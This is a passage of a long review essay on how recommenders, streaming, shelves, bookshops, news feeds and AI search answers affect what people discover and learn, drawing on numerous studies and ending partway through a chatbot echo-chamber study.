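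| Clicks by similar shoppers | 1,178 | 1,169 | 1,143 | 1,155 |
| Links between different product categories | 1,102 | 1,130 | 1,183 | 1,184 |
| The same links, plus the order of people's clicks | 1,122 | 1,346 | 1,306 | 1,340 |

People found the most-clicked product the most unexpected recommendation and were least pleased with it, presumably because it often had nothing to do with them. They were most pleased with the fourth algorithm, which the researchers designed for serendipity. They did not find its suggestions especially unexpected, but rated them best on relevance and timing. The experiment therefore supports looking beyond a shopper's usual categories when the prediction is good, but gives little support to recommending products just because they are surprising.

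People may also like a surprising selection as a whole more than its individual items. Chen and colleagues describe an earlier study in which 21 people tried a music recommender built for serendipity. Most preferred it overall to one built for accuracy, yet they rated its individual suggestions lower.

In *Convenient personalization or death of organic discovery?* (Semancik, 2026), Josh Antonuccio, a music industry specialist at Ohio University, says that Spotify once accidentally included familiar songs in recommendations meant to be entirely new, and that engagement rose sharply. This is an anecdote, but it fits the Taobao result that people like new things best when something about them is familiar.

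### Testing exploration on live platforms

Surveys record a reaction to one item, but the benefits of exploration may take months to appear. Exploration also reduces clicks at first, as in the two-topic example, so ordinary experiments often make it look useless or harmful. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023) explains why these experiments can miss the benefit. Suppose one group of viewers sees more unknown videos, and one of the videos turns out to be excellent. The system learns this and recommends the video to the comparison group too. Both groups then benefit from the discovery, but only the first was shown the videos that turned out to be bad.

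Su and colleagues at Google divided both the viewers and the videos on a short-video platform with billions of users, so that each group of viewers had its own share of the videos. For one group, the system reserved some places in the feed for new and little-watched videos. The researchers then counted how many videos succeeded after this help ended. Over three months, about 50% more videos in this group than in the comparison group passed each of several thresholds, from 10,000 to 10 million positive responses.

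In a second experiment, the researchers hid a random part of the catalogue from some viewers for four weeks. The number of satisfied daily users fell, and the loss grew over time. Su and colleagues conclude that exploration helps viewers in the long run by increasing the number of videos that get noticed. This is plausible, but neither experiment tested every step from exploration to long-term benefit. Hiding videos at random also removes established favourites, so the loss may overstate the value of newly discovered videos.

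A third experiment lasted six weeks and changed the ranking itself. The system drew each video's score at random from a range of plausible scores, so videos with little data sometimes ranked first. Viewers responded positively to 1.25% more topics, or half a topic more for someone who would have responded to 40, and the number of satisfied daily users rose. This is good evidence that exploration can broaden viewing slightly without annoying people, but the researchers did not ask viewers whether anything had surprised them.

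### Language models that propose new interests

Conventional recommenders learn which interests go together from their own users' behaviour. Language models also learn from general text, so they can suggest connections that are missing from a platform's records.

*User Feedback Alignment for LLM-powered Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Google in which one model proposes topics that are new to a viewer and another picks the ones that viewers would probably enjoy. The researchers first trained a single model on viewers' reactions to do both jobs, but it soon kept proposing a few reliable favourites, such as "cat", "BTS" and "toys". With two models, people finished more of the recommended videos and responded to more topics, though the recommendations were slightly less novel than with the proposing model alone.

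Designers must choose how far recommendations should stray from a person's interests. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Serendipitous Recommendation with Multimodal LLM*, sort videos into broad topics and narrower ones within them. They call a recommendation serendipitous if it shares the broad topic of the video just watched but not the narrow one. After a video about sourdough, one about pasta might count, but one about astronomy would not. Viewers were more satisfied with these recommendations than with ones from the same narrow topic. This supports recommending videos slightly outside what a viewer has just watched, but because the definition considers only the last video, a pasta video could count as serendipitous for somebody who watches one every day.

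In the most recent of these experiments, which ran for over 30 days, a language model described each viewer's interests in words and proposed three related new ones. *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that watch time and the number of topics people engaged with both rose by 0.04%, and the number of people with several lasting interests rose by 0.03%. These effects are real but tiny, partly because the comparison was with a highly developed system.

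Videos chosen from the new interests appeared on people's screens 40.91% less often than videos chosen from the existing ones, but people were 13.6% more likely to watch them when they appeared. The researchers take this as a sign that the ranking stage holds back good discoveries. But the ranking stage may have let through only the best of them, in which case showing more would lower the rate at which people watch them.

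Taobao reports much larger effects, but its figures cover only products that the researchers classed as serendipitous, so they are not comparable with Google's, which cover all viewing. *Bursting Filter Bubble* (2025) reports that a system using language models raised the exposure of these products by 5.7%, clicks on them by 29.56% and purchases by 27.6%, with little effect on revenue.

### Whether an accident can be arranged

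If software shows Ana a song because it predicts that she will love it, she does not find it by accident. Designed serendipity therefore looks like a contradiction under Walpole's definition. Vente and colleagues more or less accept this, writing that such suggestions should seem like lucky finds even though the algorithm selected them on purpose.

The usual argument that serendipity can be designed is that people have always arranged accidents for one another. A shopkeeper puts an unusual cheese beside the till, a librarian sets out a table of returned books, and an editor runs a story about beekeeping next to the football results. The customer did not come in for the cheese, so finding it is an accident for her, even though the shopkeeper planned it. Smets distinguishes the reasons for designing serendipity, the features of a place that make it likely, and the experience of the person who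 has it. On this view, a designer can influence how often lucky finds happen but cannot guarantee one.

Designing for serendipity is not a contradiction, because "unsought" describes the finder's intentions, not the arranger's. But a recommender differs from a shopkeeper or a librarian. The librarian does not know who will pass the table, so chance still decides which reader finds which book. A recommender predicts what a particular person will like, and the better it predicts, the less it leaves to chance. It also supplies some of what Walpole called sagacity. The prince noticed the grass himself, whereas the app had already connected Ana with the song.

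This does not seem to bother people much. In interviews by Binst and colleagues, one reason a find could feel fortuitous was that the person would have struggled to make it without the recommender. That counts against the objection, although the interviewers had asked specifically about finds made through recommenders. Kotkov and others have since proposed a definition that leaves out chance. Under it, an item is serendipitous if it helps a person towards a goal other than the ones they came with, as when Ana opens a video for fun and learns how to mend her bicycle.

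Some designs leave part of the choice to the user. Xie and Qi (2026), in *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery*, built an assistant that tells people what dominates their feed and offers buttons for changing it, including one that asks for a surprise. In a laboratory study of 28 people, those who used it explored an average of 7.4 categories, compared with 4.1 for people who had to start a chat themselves, and rated their finds as more serendipitous. People who press the surprise button are looking for something unexpected, but not for the particular item they get. *RecField* (2026) places recommendations among films laid out in space, so what people find also depends on where they happen to look.

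## Unlimited digital access compared with shelves and shops

People use "discovery" to mean both availability, the range of items a person could get if she wanted them, and encounter, the much smaller range she comes across. The two can change in opposite directions. A bookshop limits availability because shelf space costs money, and it shapes encounter by choosing which books to put on the table by the door. An online shop or streaming service removes most of the limit on availability, and people come across items through search boxes, charts and recommendations.

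Suppose the bookshop near Ruth stocks 5,000 titles and an online shop sells five million. In the bookshop, she walks past 300 covers on her way to the till. Online, she searches for a title a friend mentioned, sees it alongside 20 others, and buys it. The online shop sells a thousand times as many titles, but she sees only 21 of them, compared with 300 in the bookshop.

Economists analyse this difference in terms of search costs, which are the time, effort and money it takes to find an item and judge whether it is worth having. Digital services have made it very easy for people to find something they already have in mind. It is harder to establish whether the services also help them notice things they have never heard of.

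### The long tail

A few films, songs or books sell a great many copies, while a very large number of others sell only a few each. The journalist Chris Anderson popularised the name "long tail" for this second group, and argued in his 2006 book *The Long Tail* that it would become a large part of the market once sellers no longer depended on shelves. For that to happen, people have to find the obscure titles as well as be able to buy them. If 100 hits sell 1,000 copies each and 100,000 obscure titles sell one copy each, the tail sells as much as the hits. If only one in ten of those obscure titles is found by its buyer, the tail's share of sales drops from 50% to 9%.

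Early studies disagreed about whether wider choice online spread demand across more products. Zentner, Smith and Kaya (2012) describe several of them in *How Video Rental Patterns Change as Consumers Move Online*. In American home video sales from 2000 to 2005, the number of titles grew, but the biggest hits took a larger share of sales. A women's clothing retailer's sales were spread more evenly across products on its website than in its catalogue. Grocery shoppers, however, explored more brands in physical shops than online.

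Comparing online and offline customers can also mislead, because people who like obscure films may be more likely to rent online. To find out whether going online changes what people watch, researchers need to follow the same people as they switch from shops to online rental.

### When the video shop closes

Zentner and colleagues could do this because a large American video rental chain was closing shops. They analysed more than 49 million DVD rentals by the chain's subscribers between October 2009 and April 2010. Subscribers paid a monthly fee and kept an online list of films they wanted. The company posted them DVDs from this list, and they could also exchange DVDs at a shop. Neither option cost extra per film, so price did not influence the choice between them. A typical shop carried about 2,000 titles, while the website offered over 100,000.

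| Most-rented titles each week | Share of rentals by post | Share of rentals in shops | Estimated fall in share when a typical household stops using shops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10 | 11.0% | 47.7% | 10.7 percentage points |
| Top 50 | 26.4% | 77.6% | 10.0 percentage points |
| Top 100 | 35.1% | 84.6% | 7.3 percentage points |

The middle columns don't show that shops push people towards hits, because someone impatient to see a new release may go to a shop for it and leave older films to the post. The last column therefore uses the closures, which made it harder for households to visit a shop whatever they wanted to watch. The researchers compared each household's rentals over time. They estimated that if a household that rented the average 28% of its DVDs in shops stopped renting there, the top 100 titles would fall from about 48% of its rentals to about 41%.

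The gap between post and shops for the top 100 is about 14 points, and by this estimate the shops themselves account for roughly half of it. For the top 10, they account for essentially all of the gap. A second method, based on how far people lived from the nearest open shop, put the shops' part of the top 100 gap nearer three-quarters. All these figures involve some extrapolation, because one closure in a household's postal area lowered the share of its rentals made in shops by only 2.2 points on average.

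The larger catalogue can't be the only explanation, because the result held when the researchers looked only at the 2,000 most popular titles, which the shops and the website probably both stocked. Shops gave their best shelves to new hits, so what customers noticed may have mattered as well as what was in stock. The online list could also have had an effect, since subscribers who rarely updated it would receive older films they had chosen long before. Zentner and colleagues did not try to separate these causes, and they measured how popular the films were, not how varied each household's viewing was.

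### Paying once for all the music

Streaming changed what it costs to listen to a variety of music, as well as how much variety is available. Someone who buys songs one at a time pays for each one they try, including those they end up disliking, while a streaming subscriber can try a new artist at no extra charge.

Datta and colleagues, who found that new Spotify users played fewer top artists, also measured how much and how widely people listened. They used a service that records what its members play on many platforms, including iTunes and other software for playing their own files. They compared 507 people who started using Spotify with people who never did, matched on their earlier listening. Between six and twelve months after joining, the new users played 49% more music across all platforms. They also played more artists, songs and genres, and spread their plays more evenly.

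People whose listening had been narrow before they joined typically gained the most variety. New users also discovered more music. They replayed the average new song less than before, but they played their best discoveries more. We would expect this if trying songs cheaply lets people reject more music and so find more that they love.

The study is better evidence than the video rentals that unlimited access can broaden one person's consumption. Its main weakness is that people chose when to join. Someone may subscribe because they have just become curious about music, and matching on past listening cannot account for such a recent change. Some of the added variety also comes from playing more music, although that alone would not spread plays more evenly. The study compares streaming with people's own collections of recordings, so it can't show how streaming compares with browsing in a good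 record shop.

### Books beside the book

The main argument for shelves is that they support browsing. *Not all who wander are lost* (McKay, Twidale and Buchanan, 2025) uses the information scientist Marcia Bates's description of browsing, in which a person glimpses a whole scene, picks something out, examines it, and then takes it or leaves it. Library shelves suit this well, but a list of search results suits it less well because it usually shows only a few items and people have to leave the list to examine one.

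If people browse library shelves, they should sometimes borrow a book they noticed beside the one they came for. In *Lend me some sugar*, McKay, Smith and Chang (2014) looked for evidence of this in loan records from six academic libraries in Ohio. Readers borrowed more of the books shelved within five places of a loaned book than of those around an unloaned one.

Search could also lead people to borrow neighbouring books, since a catalogue search for "Roman roads" may list two books that stand together on the shelf. McKay, Buchanan and Chang (2015), in *Tyranny of Distance*, therefore compared the two explanations in the same libraries. They took pairs of books borrowed on the same day and checked whether the two were closer on the shelf or in the results of a title search. Their counts for the six libraries add up to 729 loans that the shelf explained better and 360 that search explained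 better, out of 4,926, so neither explained most loans.

The loan records do not identify the borrowers, so two students on the same course could have borrowed the neighbouring books. Other evidence makes browsing the more likely explanation. In a 1993 study that McKay and colleagues cite, over half of the people who found one book by searching borrowed at least one more. At several of the Ohio libraries, the pattern was also stronger on quiet days, when people presumably had more time to look around. At Case Western Reserve University, for example, neighbouring loans equalled 14% of all loans on Saturdays, the quietest day, and 7% on Wednesdays, the busiest.

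Shelves mostly lead people to similar books. Readers seldom borrowed neighbouring books from either side of a change of subject. In equal samples from Case Western, McKay and colleagues counted 18 neighbouring loans where the change of subject was minor and 2 where it was larger. Somebody who goes to the shelf for a book on Roman roads may come home with one on Roman bridges, but is unlikely to come across one on beekeeping there. In this way shelves are like a recommender that suggests similar items, except that every reader sees the same shelf.

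### Print and electronic books in one library

*Down the Superhighway in a Single Tome* (McKay, Smith and Chang, 2015) compares print books with e-books at Swinburne University of Technology in Australia, using records from four months of 2013. Readers found both through the same search system, but only the print books had shelves to browse.

| | Print books | E-books |
|---|---|---|
| Titles in the collection | 114,937 | 15,692 |
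| Share of loans in which the reader took more than one book at a time | 59% | 16% |
| Typical distance between books that a reader took together, in places along the shelf | 56 | 712 |
| Different books per reader | 2.7 | 3.1 |

E-books have no shelf, so the researchers put the titles in the order they would have had on one. The difference in distance is even larger relative to collection size, because the e-book collection was much smaller. A gap of 56 places is about 0.05% of the print collection, and a gap of 712 is about 4.5% of the e-book collection.

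People evidently browse the shelves, but they don't end up with more books than e-book readers do. E-book readers borrowed one title at a time, came back more often, and used a slightly larger number of different books overall. McKay and colleagues conclude that convenience affected how much people read more than browsing did. Print readers also borrowed books on closely related subjects, while e-book readers' choices were more varied, which is evidence against shelves as a source of breadth.

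The comparison is not exact. People carry home piles of print books to save trips and may never open half of them, whereas the library counted an e-book as borrowed only when the reader had gone beyond a short sample. The two loan systems also identified readers differently, so the researchers could not tell whether the same person behaved differently with each format. E-book readers may simply have had more reading to do.

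### The cost of looking around

Browsing also takes time from people who came for one thing. Waugh, McKay and Makri (2017), in *'Too Much Serendipity'*, watched five students look for "something that appeals to you" in a university library. Four said in various ways that the shelves offered more than they could follow up. One complained that serendipity could distract somebody with a topic in mind. Another found an interesting book while fetching a different one, but felt she had to ignore it and get on with her work. Some also worried about making noise or getting in other people's way in the narrow aisles.

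The study had only five participants, all training to be librarians, so it cannot show how common such feelings are. But it identifies a drawback that studies of borrowing miss. Shelves can delay visitors as well as lead them to lucky finds, and the same person may have either experience on different days.

Software could in principle offer both unlimited access and shelf-like browsing, with browsing tools that appear only when somebody wants them. McKay, Twidale and Buchanan report that tools built specifically for digital browsing have largely failed, because no single one has met all of people's needs. They argue that people use search to browse instead. A reader might search for "Norwegian crime novels" without wanting a particular one, then look through the results as they would a shelf. The argument is based on a review of earlier research, and it does not show how often people do this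 or how widely they then read.

### When bookshops close

*The Substitutability between Brick-and-Mortar Stores and e-Commerce* (Götz, Herold and colleagues, 2020) uses German sales data to test whether online shops replace everything that bookshops do. If they did, people would buy as many books after a shop closed as before. German law fixes the price of new books, so a reader whose local shop closes can buy the same book online at the same price.

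Sales of printed books in Germany fell by about 11% from 2011 to 2017, while the number of bookshops fell by about 20%, according to researchers writing in the LSE Business Review. They estimate that the closures explain a third of the lost print sales, or 11.3 million books. When they included e-books, the closures explained 26% of the fall in sales. Some former customers apparently bought fewer books instead of moving online.

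When an average bookshop closed, annual sales of fiction fell by around 4,250 books and sales of non-fiction by around 1,340. This fits the idea that shops help readers come across books they weren't looking for. Someone who needs a guide to tax law knows what to search for, but someone who wants a good novel may not know which one. Götz and colleagues suggest that readers value a shop's advice, atmosphere and presentation.

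The size of the effect is uncertain because falling sales also cause shops to close, and the estimate depends on how well the researchers separated the two directions of causation. The 2020 working paper by Götz and colleagues attributes between 26% and 55% of the decline from 2014 to 2017 to closures. The study was published in the *Journal of Cultural Economics* in December 2025, and the subject has become more pressing since they collected their data. Tischer (2025), in *Neue Statistik*, reports official figures showing that the number of German bookshops fell by 24% in five years while the book trade's total revenue remained stable. Even when revenue is stable, people may be buying fewer books at higher prices, as they did between 2011 and 2017.

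The German study counts copies, so it cannot show whether the remaining readers chose from a narrower range. Italy offers better evidence on variety because a change in its law affected shops but not the number of new books publishers brought out. From September 2011, Italian bookshops could discount new books by no more than 15% of the cover price. Genakos, Pagliero and colleagues (2025), in *Cultural Exception?*, compared sales in Italy with sales of similar books in Switzerland, where Italian is also an official language and no such law applied.

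Publishers produced no more new titles than before, and availability stayed the same. But readers began buying many books that had previously sold few copies or none, especially in independent shops, so sales spread over more titles.

The researchers attribute this to the service that shops provide. Before the law, a reader could get advice in a small shop and then buy the book for less elsewhere, so the shop had little reason to offer advice. The law made buying elsewhere less tempting. Employment in very small bookshops was higher afterwards, and in online reviews customers praise independent shops for staff suggestions, events and the chance to discover books. This evidence is indirect because the researchers inferred booksellers' extra effort from sales and did not observe them at work.

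Prices at independent shops also rose by 7.8%, though chains' prices fell slightly. Genakos and colleagues estimate that higher prices cost readers about €39 million over two years and that the greater demand was worth almost €116 million to them. The second estimate is less certain, since it assumes that people bought more because the shops served them better.

Italian readers moved away from bestsellers when the law protected small shops, but American film renters moved away from hits when shops closed. The kind of shop probably explains the difference. A chain video shop filled its best shelves with new releases, while an independent bookseller can recommend an old novel that a customer would not have asked for. *Tales of Tails* (Lüke, 2024) similarly found that bestsellers made up more of the sales in German chain bookshops from 2011 to 2018, while independent shops sold a more diverse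 range of older titles.

Lüke also found that the long tail made up a negligible share of sales, both online and in shops. Online shops and independent bookshops did better with moderately popular books, which he calls the "middle tail". His data cover about 50,000 top-selling titles, so they are better evidence about moderately popular books than about the rarest ones. Still, they suggest that unlimited shelf space has mostly helped books that were already fairly well known.

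### Whether online journals narrowed what scientists cite

The same question arose when scientific journals moved from library shelves to the internet. In *Electronic Publication and the Narrowing of Science and Scholarship*, University of Chicago sociologist James Evans (2008) argued that greater availability had narrowed the range of research that researchers used. He analysed a database of 34 million articles together with records of when journals' issues became available online. As more issues came online, researchers cited newer articles, and fewer different journals and articles.

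Evans attributed this to how people find articles. A reader leafing through a bound volume passes articles she did not come for, some of which may turn out to matter. Online, she goes straight to the relevant articles and then follows their links to the ones everybody else cites. Searching online is more efficient, but Evans suggested that it could lead researchers to agree too soon and build on a narrower range of ideas.

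In *The Decline in the Concentration of Citations, 1900–2007*, Larivière, Gingras and Archambault (2009) disputed the finding. For papers in the natural sciences, medicine, the social sciences and the humanities, they calculated the share that received any citation, the share needed to account for 20%, 50% and 80% of all citations, and the sum of the squares of each paper's share of citations. By all these measures, citations became more widely spread.

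The two results conflict less than they seem to. Evans estimated the effect of putting a journal online, whereas Larivière and colleagues described the overall trend, which also reflects many other changes. For example, if researchers write longer reference lists, more papers will receive at least one citation, even if online search makes each list more conventional than it would have been. The overall trend shows that science as a whole was not citing an ever smaller set of papers, but online access could still have made citations narrower than they would otherwise have been.

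Evans's explanation is less certain than his statistics. Citations show which papers researchers used in their published work, but nobody recorded what else they saw while browsing print journals. People who leafed through journals may have read more widely and still cited the same articles.

### Whether large selections put people off

A catalogue can also be so large that people give up on choosing. *When Choice Is Demotivating* (2000) describes the best-known experiment on this, in which the psychologists Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper set up a tasting table in a Californian grocery shop. The table held 24 flavours of jam at some times and 6 at others. The larger display attracted 60% of passing customers and the smaller one 40%. But only 3% of those who stopped at the larger display bought a jar, compared with 30% at the smaller one. Of everyone who walked past, under 2% bought jam when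 there were 24 flavours and about 12% when there were 6.

This effect, known as choice overload, proved hard to reproduce. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 50 published and unpublished experiments with about 5,000 participants and found an average effect of almost zero. The results varied a great deal, with more options discouraging people in some experiments and helping them in others.

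*Choice Overload* (Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman, 2015) examined 99 results covering about 7,200 people to find the reasons for that variation. Overload was more likely when the options were hard to compare, when the decision was difficult (for instance, because people were short of time), and when people did not know what they liked. It also depended on whether they had come to choose something or only to look. Once the researchers accounted for these conditions, large selections did have a reliable effect. The reviews agree that a large selection is not harmful in itself, and differ mainly on whether the conditions that make it harmful are predictable.

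Overload should be less of a problem on a streaming service, because people can try a song and skip it without having to buy it, many already know what they like, and the home screen shows only a small part of the catalogue. Listening also rose among the new Spotify users Datta and colleagues studied, which is evidence against the idea that millions of songs stop people from choosing. Overload seems more likely for someone looking for a novel in an online shop with no idea what she wants. This might explain why some of the German readers stopped buying, though Götz and colleagues did not test it.

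Even where choice overload occurs, it is evidence only about whether people choose and how they feel about choosing. The jam experiment, for example, did not measure the variety of jams customers chose. A person overwhelmed by choice might return to a familiar favourite or let a recommender choose, and these could have opposite effects on the range of what she reads, watches or hears.

### The comparison nobody has made

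No study seems to have measured how varied the same people's choices were when they used a well-stocked shelf, a search box and a personalised feed. Zentner and colleagues came closest by following households as they moved away from video shops, but they measured the popularity of what people rented. Datta and colleagues did measure individual variety, but their listeners gained a larger catalogue, free trials and recommendations all at once. The bookshop studies cover whole countries rather than individual readers, and the library studies cannot track a reader who moves from physical shelves to digital access.

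Such a comparison would also face a difficulty that online experiments avoid. A streaming service can log every title it shows, so researchers can separate exposure from consumption, but a bookshop records only what it sells. If Ruth reads the backs of six books and buys one, she has learned that the other five exist, and may ask for one of them a year later. The shop's sales figures show only the book she bought, and if she orders one of the others online, the website will count it as the result of a search.

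## What people learn from news feeds, entertainment choice and AI answers

Ruth can read the backs of six books and learn little more than that they exist, and she may have forgotten most of them by the weekend. The same is true of news. If she scrolls past the headline "Central bank raises interest rates", she has encountered the story. If she opens the article and can then tell her brother why his mortgage will cost more, she has understood it. If she can still explain it a fortnight later, she has remembered it.

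Logs mainly show what people saw and opened. To measure what they understood and remember, researchers have to ask them questions or have them write something. They also have to ask separately how informed people feel, because someone can feel well informed and still fail a quiz. A person may learn very little from a varied feed, or a lot about a few things from a narrow one.

### When the news was hard to avoid

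Incidental exposure means coming across news without looking for it. American television once produced a lot of it, as Prior explains in *News vs. Entertainment* (2005). In the 1960s and 1970s, most viewers first decided to watch television and then picked the programme they minded least. In one study from the early 1970s, 40% said they watched programmes because they came on the channel that was already playing or because somebody else wanted to see them. The networks all showed news around dinner time and late in the evening, so people who had sat down for a comedy often also saw the news and learned some politics from it.

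Cable television and the internet let people watch what they like at any hour. Prior argues that this widens the gap in political knowledge, because people who like news can get more of it and people who prefer entertainment can avoid the news. It would also explain why Americans' average political knowledge had barely changed although far more political information was available, since gains among people who like news could have cancelled out losses among those who prefer entertainment.

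To test the argument, Prior surveyed 2,358 Americans in early 2002 and questioned 1,650 of them again in April 2003. People chose their favourites from ten kinds of programme. Those who put news first scored 0 for entertainment preference, those who put it fourth scored 3, those who were indifferent to it scored 4, and those who disliked it scored 5. Prior then estimated how a person's knowledge in 2003 depended on this preference and on access to cable and the internet, after adjusting for knowledge in 2002, education, income and other differences. By his estimates, the effect of having both cable and home internet, compared with having neither, is

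change in knowledge score = 0.43 + 0.66 − (0.23 + 0.22) × r = 1.09 − 0.45r

where r is the preference score. Somebody who puts news first gains 1.09 points, on a scale where the predicted scores run from about 7.5 to 10.5. Somebody who is indifferent to news loses 0.71. The effect turns negative between r = 2 and r = 3, so by these estimates the 30% of people who ranked news among their top three gained from having more choice and the other 70% lost.

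Among people with both cable and internet, those who liked watching news most knew about 27% more than those who disliked it. The difference between the most and least educated was only about 9%. Among people with neither cable nor internet, preferences made little difference to knowledge. Self-reported voting followed the same pattern.

The size of the gap is doubtful, because most Americans got cable many years before 2002. If the gap grew by a quarter in one year, it would soon have become enormous at that rate. More likely, part of the gap already existed in 2002, and the single quiz that year measured people's knowledge too imperfectly to show it. People also chose whether to pay for cable, which may explain some of the difference, although Prior found similar effects in 1996 and 2000, when the proportion of people with both cable and internet was very different.

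Those checks used other national surveys, with cruder measures of preference. The cable result for knowledge held up, but the internet result was not statistically significant and was in the opposite direction to the one Prior predicted. His argument about knowledge is therefore better supported for cable television than for the internet.

### News that arrives in a feed

Feeds could bring back some of the old incidental exposure. Someone who opens Instagram to see a friend's holiday photos may find a news post between them, much as the comedy fan used to find the evening news. But unlike a broadcast schedule, a feed adapts to the person. X's algorithm, for instance, showed people much less news than the chronological feed did. If someone tends to skip news, the software can remove it from their feed without their asking.

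Some people expect the news to reach them even if they don't look for it. *Believing “news will find me” is linked to sharing fake news* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study suggesting that this belief makes people more likely to share false or exaggerated stories. The study doesn't show how much these people know, but it suggests that waiting for news is a poor substitute for seeking it.

Dreston and Neubaum (2025) report in *Navigating Social Media News Use* that studies consistently find that general social media use leaves people's political knowledge unchanged but makes them feel more knowledgeable. However, some users may see almost no news in their feeds, which would give them little chance to learn from it.

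Altay, Hoes and Wojcieszak (2025), in *Following news on social media boosts knowledge, belief accuracy and trust*, tested the effect of adding news to people's feeds. They recruited 3,395 Instagram and WhatsApp users in France and Germany who did not already follow the accounts in the study. They asked a random half to follow two news accounts for two weeks with notifications on, while the others followed accounts about subjects such as cooking, cinema or art. The news accounts, such as France Info, were generally trusted and impartial. The final quiz included questions about events during those two weeks, so nobody could have known those answers beforehand.

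The group that followed news gained 0.12 more correct answers than the other group, or about one extra answer for every eight people. They also recognised more true news stories and got better at telling true stories from false ones, because they believed more of the true stories. They did not become more sceptical of the false ones. Their trust in news rose by 0.13 points on a six-point scale. Those who fully followed the instructions gained 0.21 answers, though they may differ from people who didn't.

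These effects are small, but they came from only two accounts over two weeks. The researchers tested people at the end of the two weeks, not straight after each post, so the quiz measured some memory as well as exposure. The result also reverses the pattern Dreston and Neubaum describe, since people knew more but did not feel better informed.

The experiment doesn't fully resolve Prior's worry. Participants saw the posts without looking for them, but only after agreeing to follow news accounts that the researchers had chosen for their reliability. Many people who prefer entertainment would presumably never follow a news account without encouragement. Following the accounts also didn't increase interest in news or politics, so there is no sign that it turned entertainment seekers into news seekers.

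Advertisements can reach such people without their agreement. For *Ad-based social media interventions increase belief accuracy and generate pro-social opinions* (2026), Wertz, Babińska and colleagues put factual advertisements about climate change, Covid-19 vaccines, media literacy and election integrity into the Instagram feeds of people who do not use news. They report that, across 48 field tests, the advertisements made people's beliefs more accurate. These were quasi-experiments, a weaker design than full randomisation, and the campaigns covered a few chosen subjects instead of the day's news. Still, they are closer to the old accidental exposure than the Altay study is, and they suggest that people who avoid news can learn from it when it appears.

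What people learn also depends on which posts they see and in what order. A controlled experiment with about 1,500 participants showed that simple changes to how software samples and ranks posts can alter the beliefs people form (Max Planck Institute for Human Development, *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form*, 2026). These changes can make beliefs more or less accurate, so an algorithm could in principle help people learn from the same posts.

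### AI answers on a newspaper's website

An AI answer selects sources, as a recommender does, but it also summarises them. People can take in some of the content without opening a source, so clicks no longer show everything they have consumed.

*Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines how AI answers affect the range of what people read. It uses data from an experiment that *The Washington Post* ran on its site from 1 October to 7 November 2024. The newspaper assigned each of 37,561 readers to one of two versions of its search the first time they used it. Of these, 26,639 saw the usual ranked list of articles, and 10,922 saw the same kind of list below an AI answer that cited up to five articles. Both versions searched the same archive.

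The researchers used software to estimate what share of each article belonged to each of 58 topics. For each AI answer, they averaged these shares across the articles it cited. To see how much readers had in common, they also defined a "shared" core of the 14 topics that reached the most readers in the group with ordinary search.

| | Ordinary search | With AI answers: answers and opened articles | With AI answers: opened articles only |
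|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number of topics, average reader | 4.58 | 5.55 | 4.61 |
| Share of the ten most popular topics, average reader | 40.7% | 36.7% | 38.1% |
| Effective number of topics, whole audience | 44.4 | 46.4 | 45.3 |
| Readers reached by a shared topic | 36.9% | 55.4% | 35.1% |

With the AI answers included, the range of information widened both for each reader and for the audience as a whole, and the amount of shared information per reader rose by 69%. Range and overlap could grow together because readers consumed more of everything. Information on topics outside the shared core rose faster, by 95%, so the core's share of the total fell from about 50% to 46%.

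If we count only the articles people opened, most of this disappears. The effective number of topics for the average reader rose from 4.58 to 4.61, which was not statistically significant. Opened articles did shift somewhat towards less popular topics. But AI answers accounted for 98% of the increase in shared information, so the main finding depends on counting an answer shown on the screen as read.

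The researchers counted an AI answer as equal to an article, which is a generous assumption. Answers made up 42% of all the information in the AI group by that count, but only about 6% of the words. Total information per reader rose by 82%, while the number of words in opened articles and answers rose by 14% and time on article and search pages rose by 20%.

Averaging the cited articles can also make an answer look broader than it is. Suppose Ruth searches for "hurricane insurance" and the answer cites one article about storms, one about insurance and one about politics in Florida. She counts as having consumed three topics equally, even if the answer says a lot about insurance and mentions the storm only once. But when Lee and colleagues estimated topics from the text of the answers instead, the average reader's effective number of topics rose by 4.22 rather than 0.97. With the original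 method and a different model of topics, it rose by only 0.32. Every version shows broadening, but the amount is very uncertain.

The comparison of individual readers also shares a problem with the Spotify podcast experiment, because it includes only people who consumed at least two articles or answers. Since answers count, 61% of the AI group qualified, compared with 30% of the other group, so the two sets of readers may no longer be alike. When only opened articles count, the proportions are 31% and 30%, which makes that comparison fairer. It shows no narrowing or broadening in the number of topics each reader covered.

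The average similarity between two readers' mixes of topics rose in a similar way, from 0.026 with ordinary search to 0.068 with AI answers, where 1 would mean identical mixes. Lee and colleagues scored a pair as 0 if either reader had consumed nothing they could measure, as was true of about 40% of readers with ordinary search and 11% with AI answers. Without those pairs, the averages are roughly 0.070 and 0.086, so most of the increase came from more readers having something to compare.

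The AI answers changed what people did after a search. With ordinary search, 52.9% of searches led directly to an article, compared with 46.4% with AI answers (32.1% from the ordinary list and 14.3% from articles cited in the answer). Browsing elsewhere on the site fell from 15.5% to 10.8%, and the share of searches followed by another search doubled, from 10.4% to 21.6%. Because people searched 29% more often, article consumption per reader still rose by about 6%. People may have searched more because the answers made them curious, or because the answers hadn't told them what they wanted to know.

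All the articles came from one newspaper, so the experiment did not test whether AI answers widen the range of publishers people rely on. A service such as Google or Perplexity could cover more topics while sending readers to fewer publishers. *The Washington Post* assigned readers to the two groups itself and did not disclose how its software did so. The groups differed slightly before their first search, but adjusting for the differences hardly changed the results.

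The experiment did not test what readers knew, so it is evidence only about what they encountered. AI answers also appear only when someone asks a question, so they add nothing for people who never search for news. These readers had searched a newspaper's site, so they were already news seekers in Prior's sense.

### How a question can narrow the answer

The experiment at *The Washington Post* measured the range of topics rather than viewpoints. *Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024) studied viewpoints. It asked 115 Americans to research a controversial question, such as whether the government should provide universal health care, and then write a short essay. Participants used ordinary web search, a chatbot built on GPT-4, or the same chatbot with links to its sources. All three systems searched the same collection of documents, which contained arguments for and against.

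The researchers counted the queries that favoured the person's existing opinion, subtracted those that went against it, and divided by the total number. Someone who asks three questions in favour and two against scores 20%.

| | Web search | Chatbot | Chatbot with links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries leaning towards the person's own view | 1.5% | 15.0% | 16.2% |
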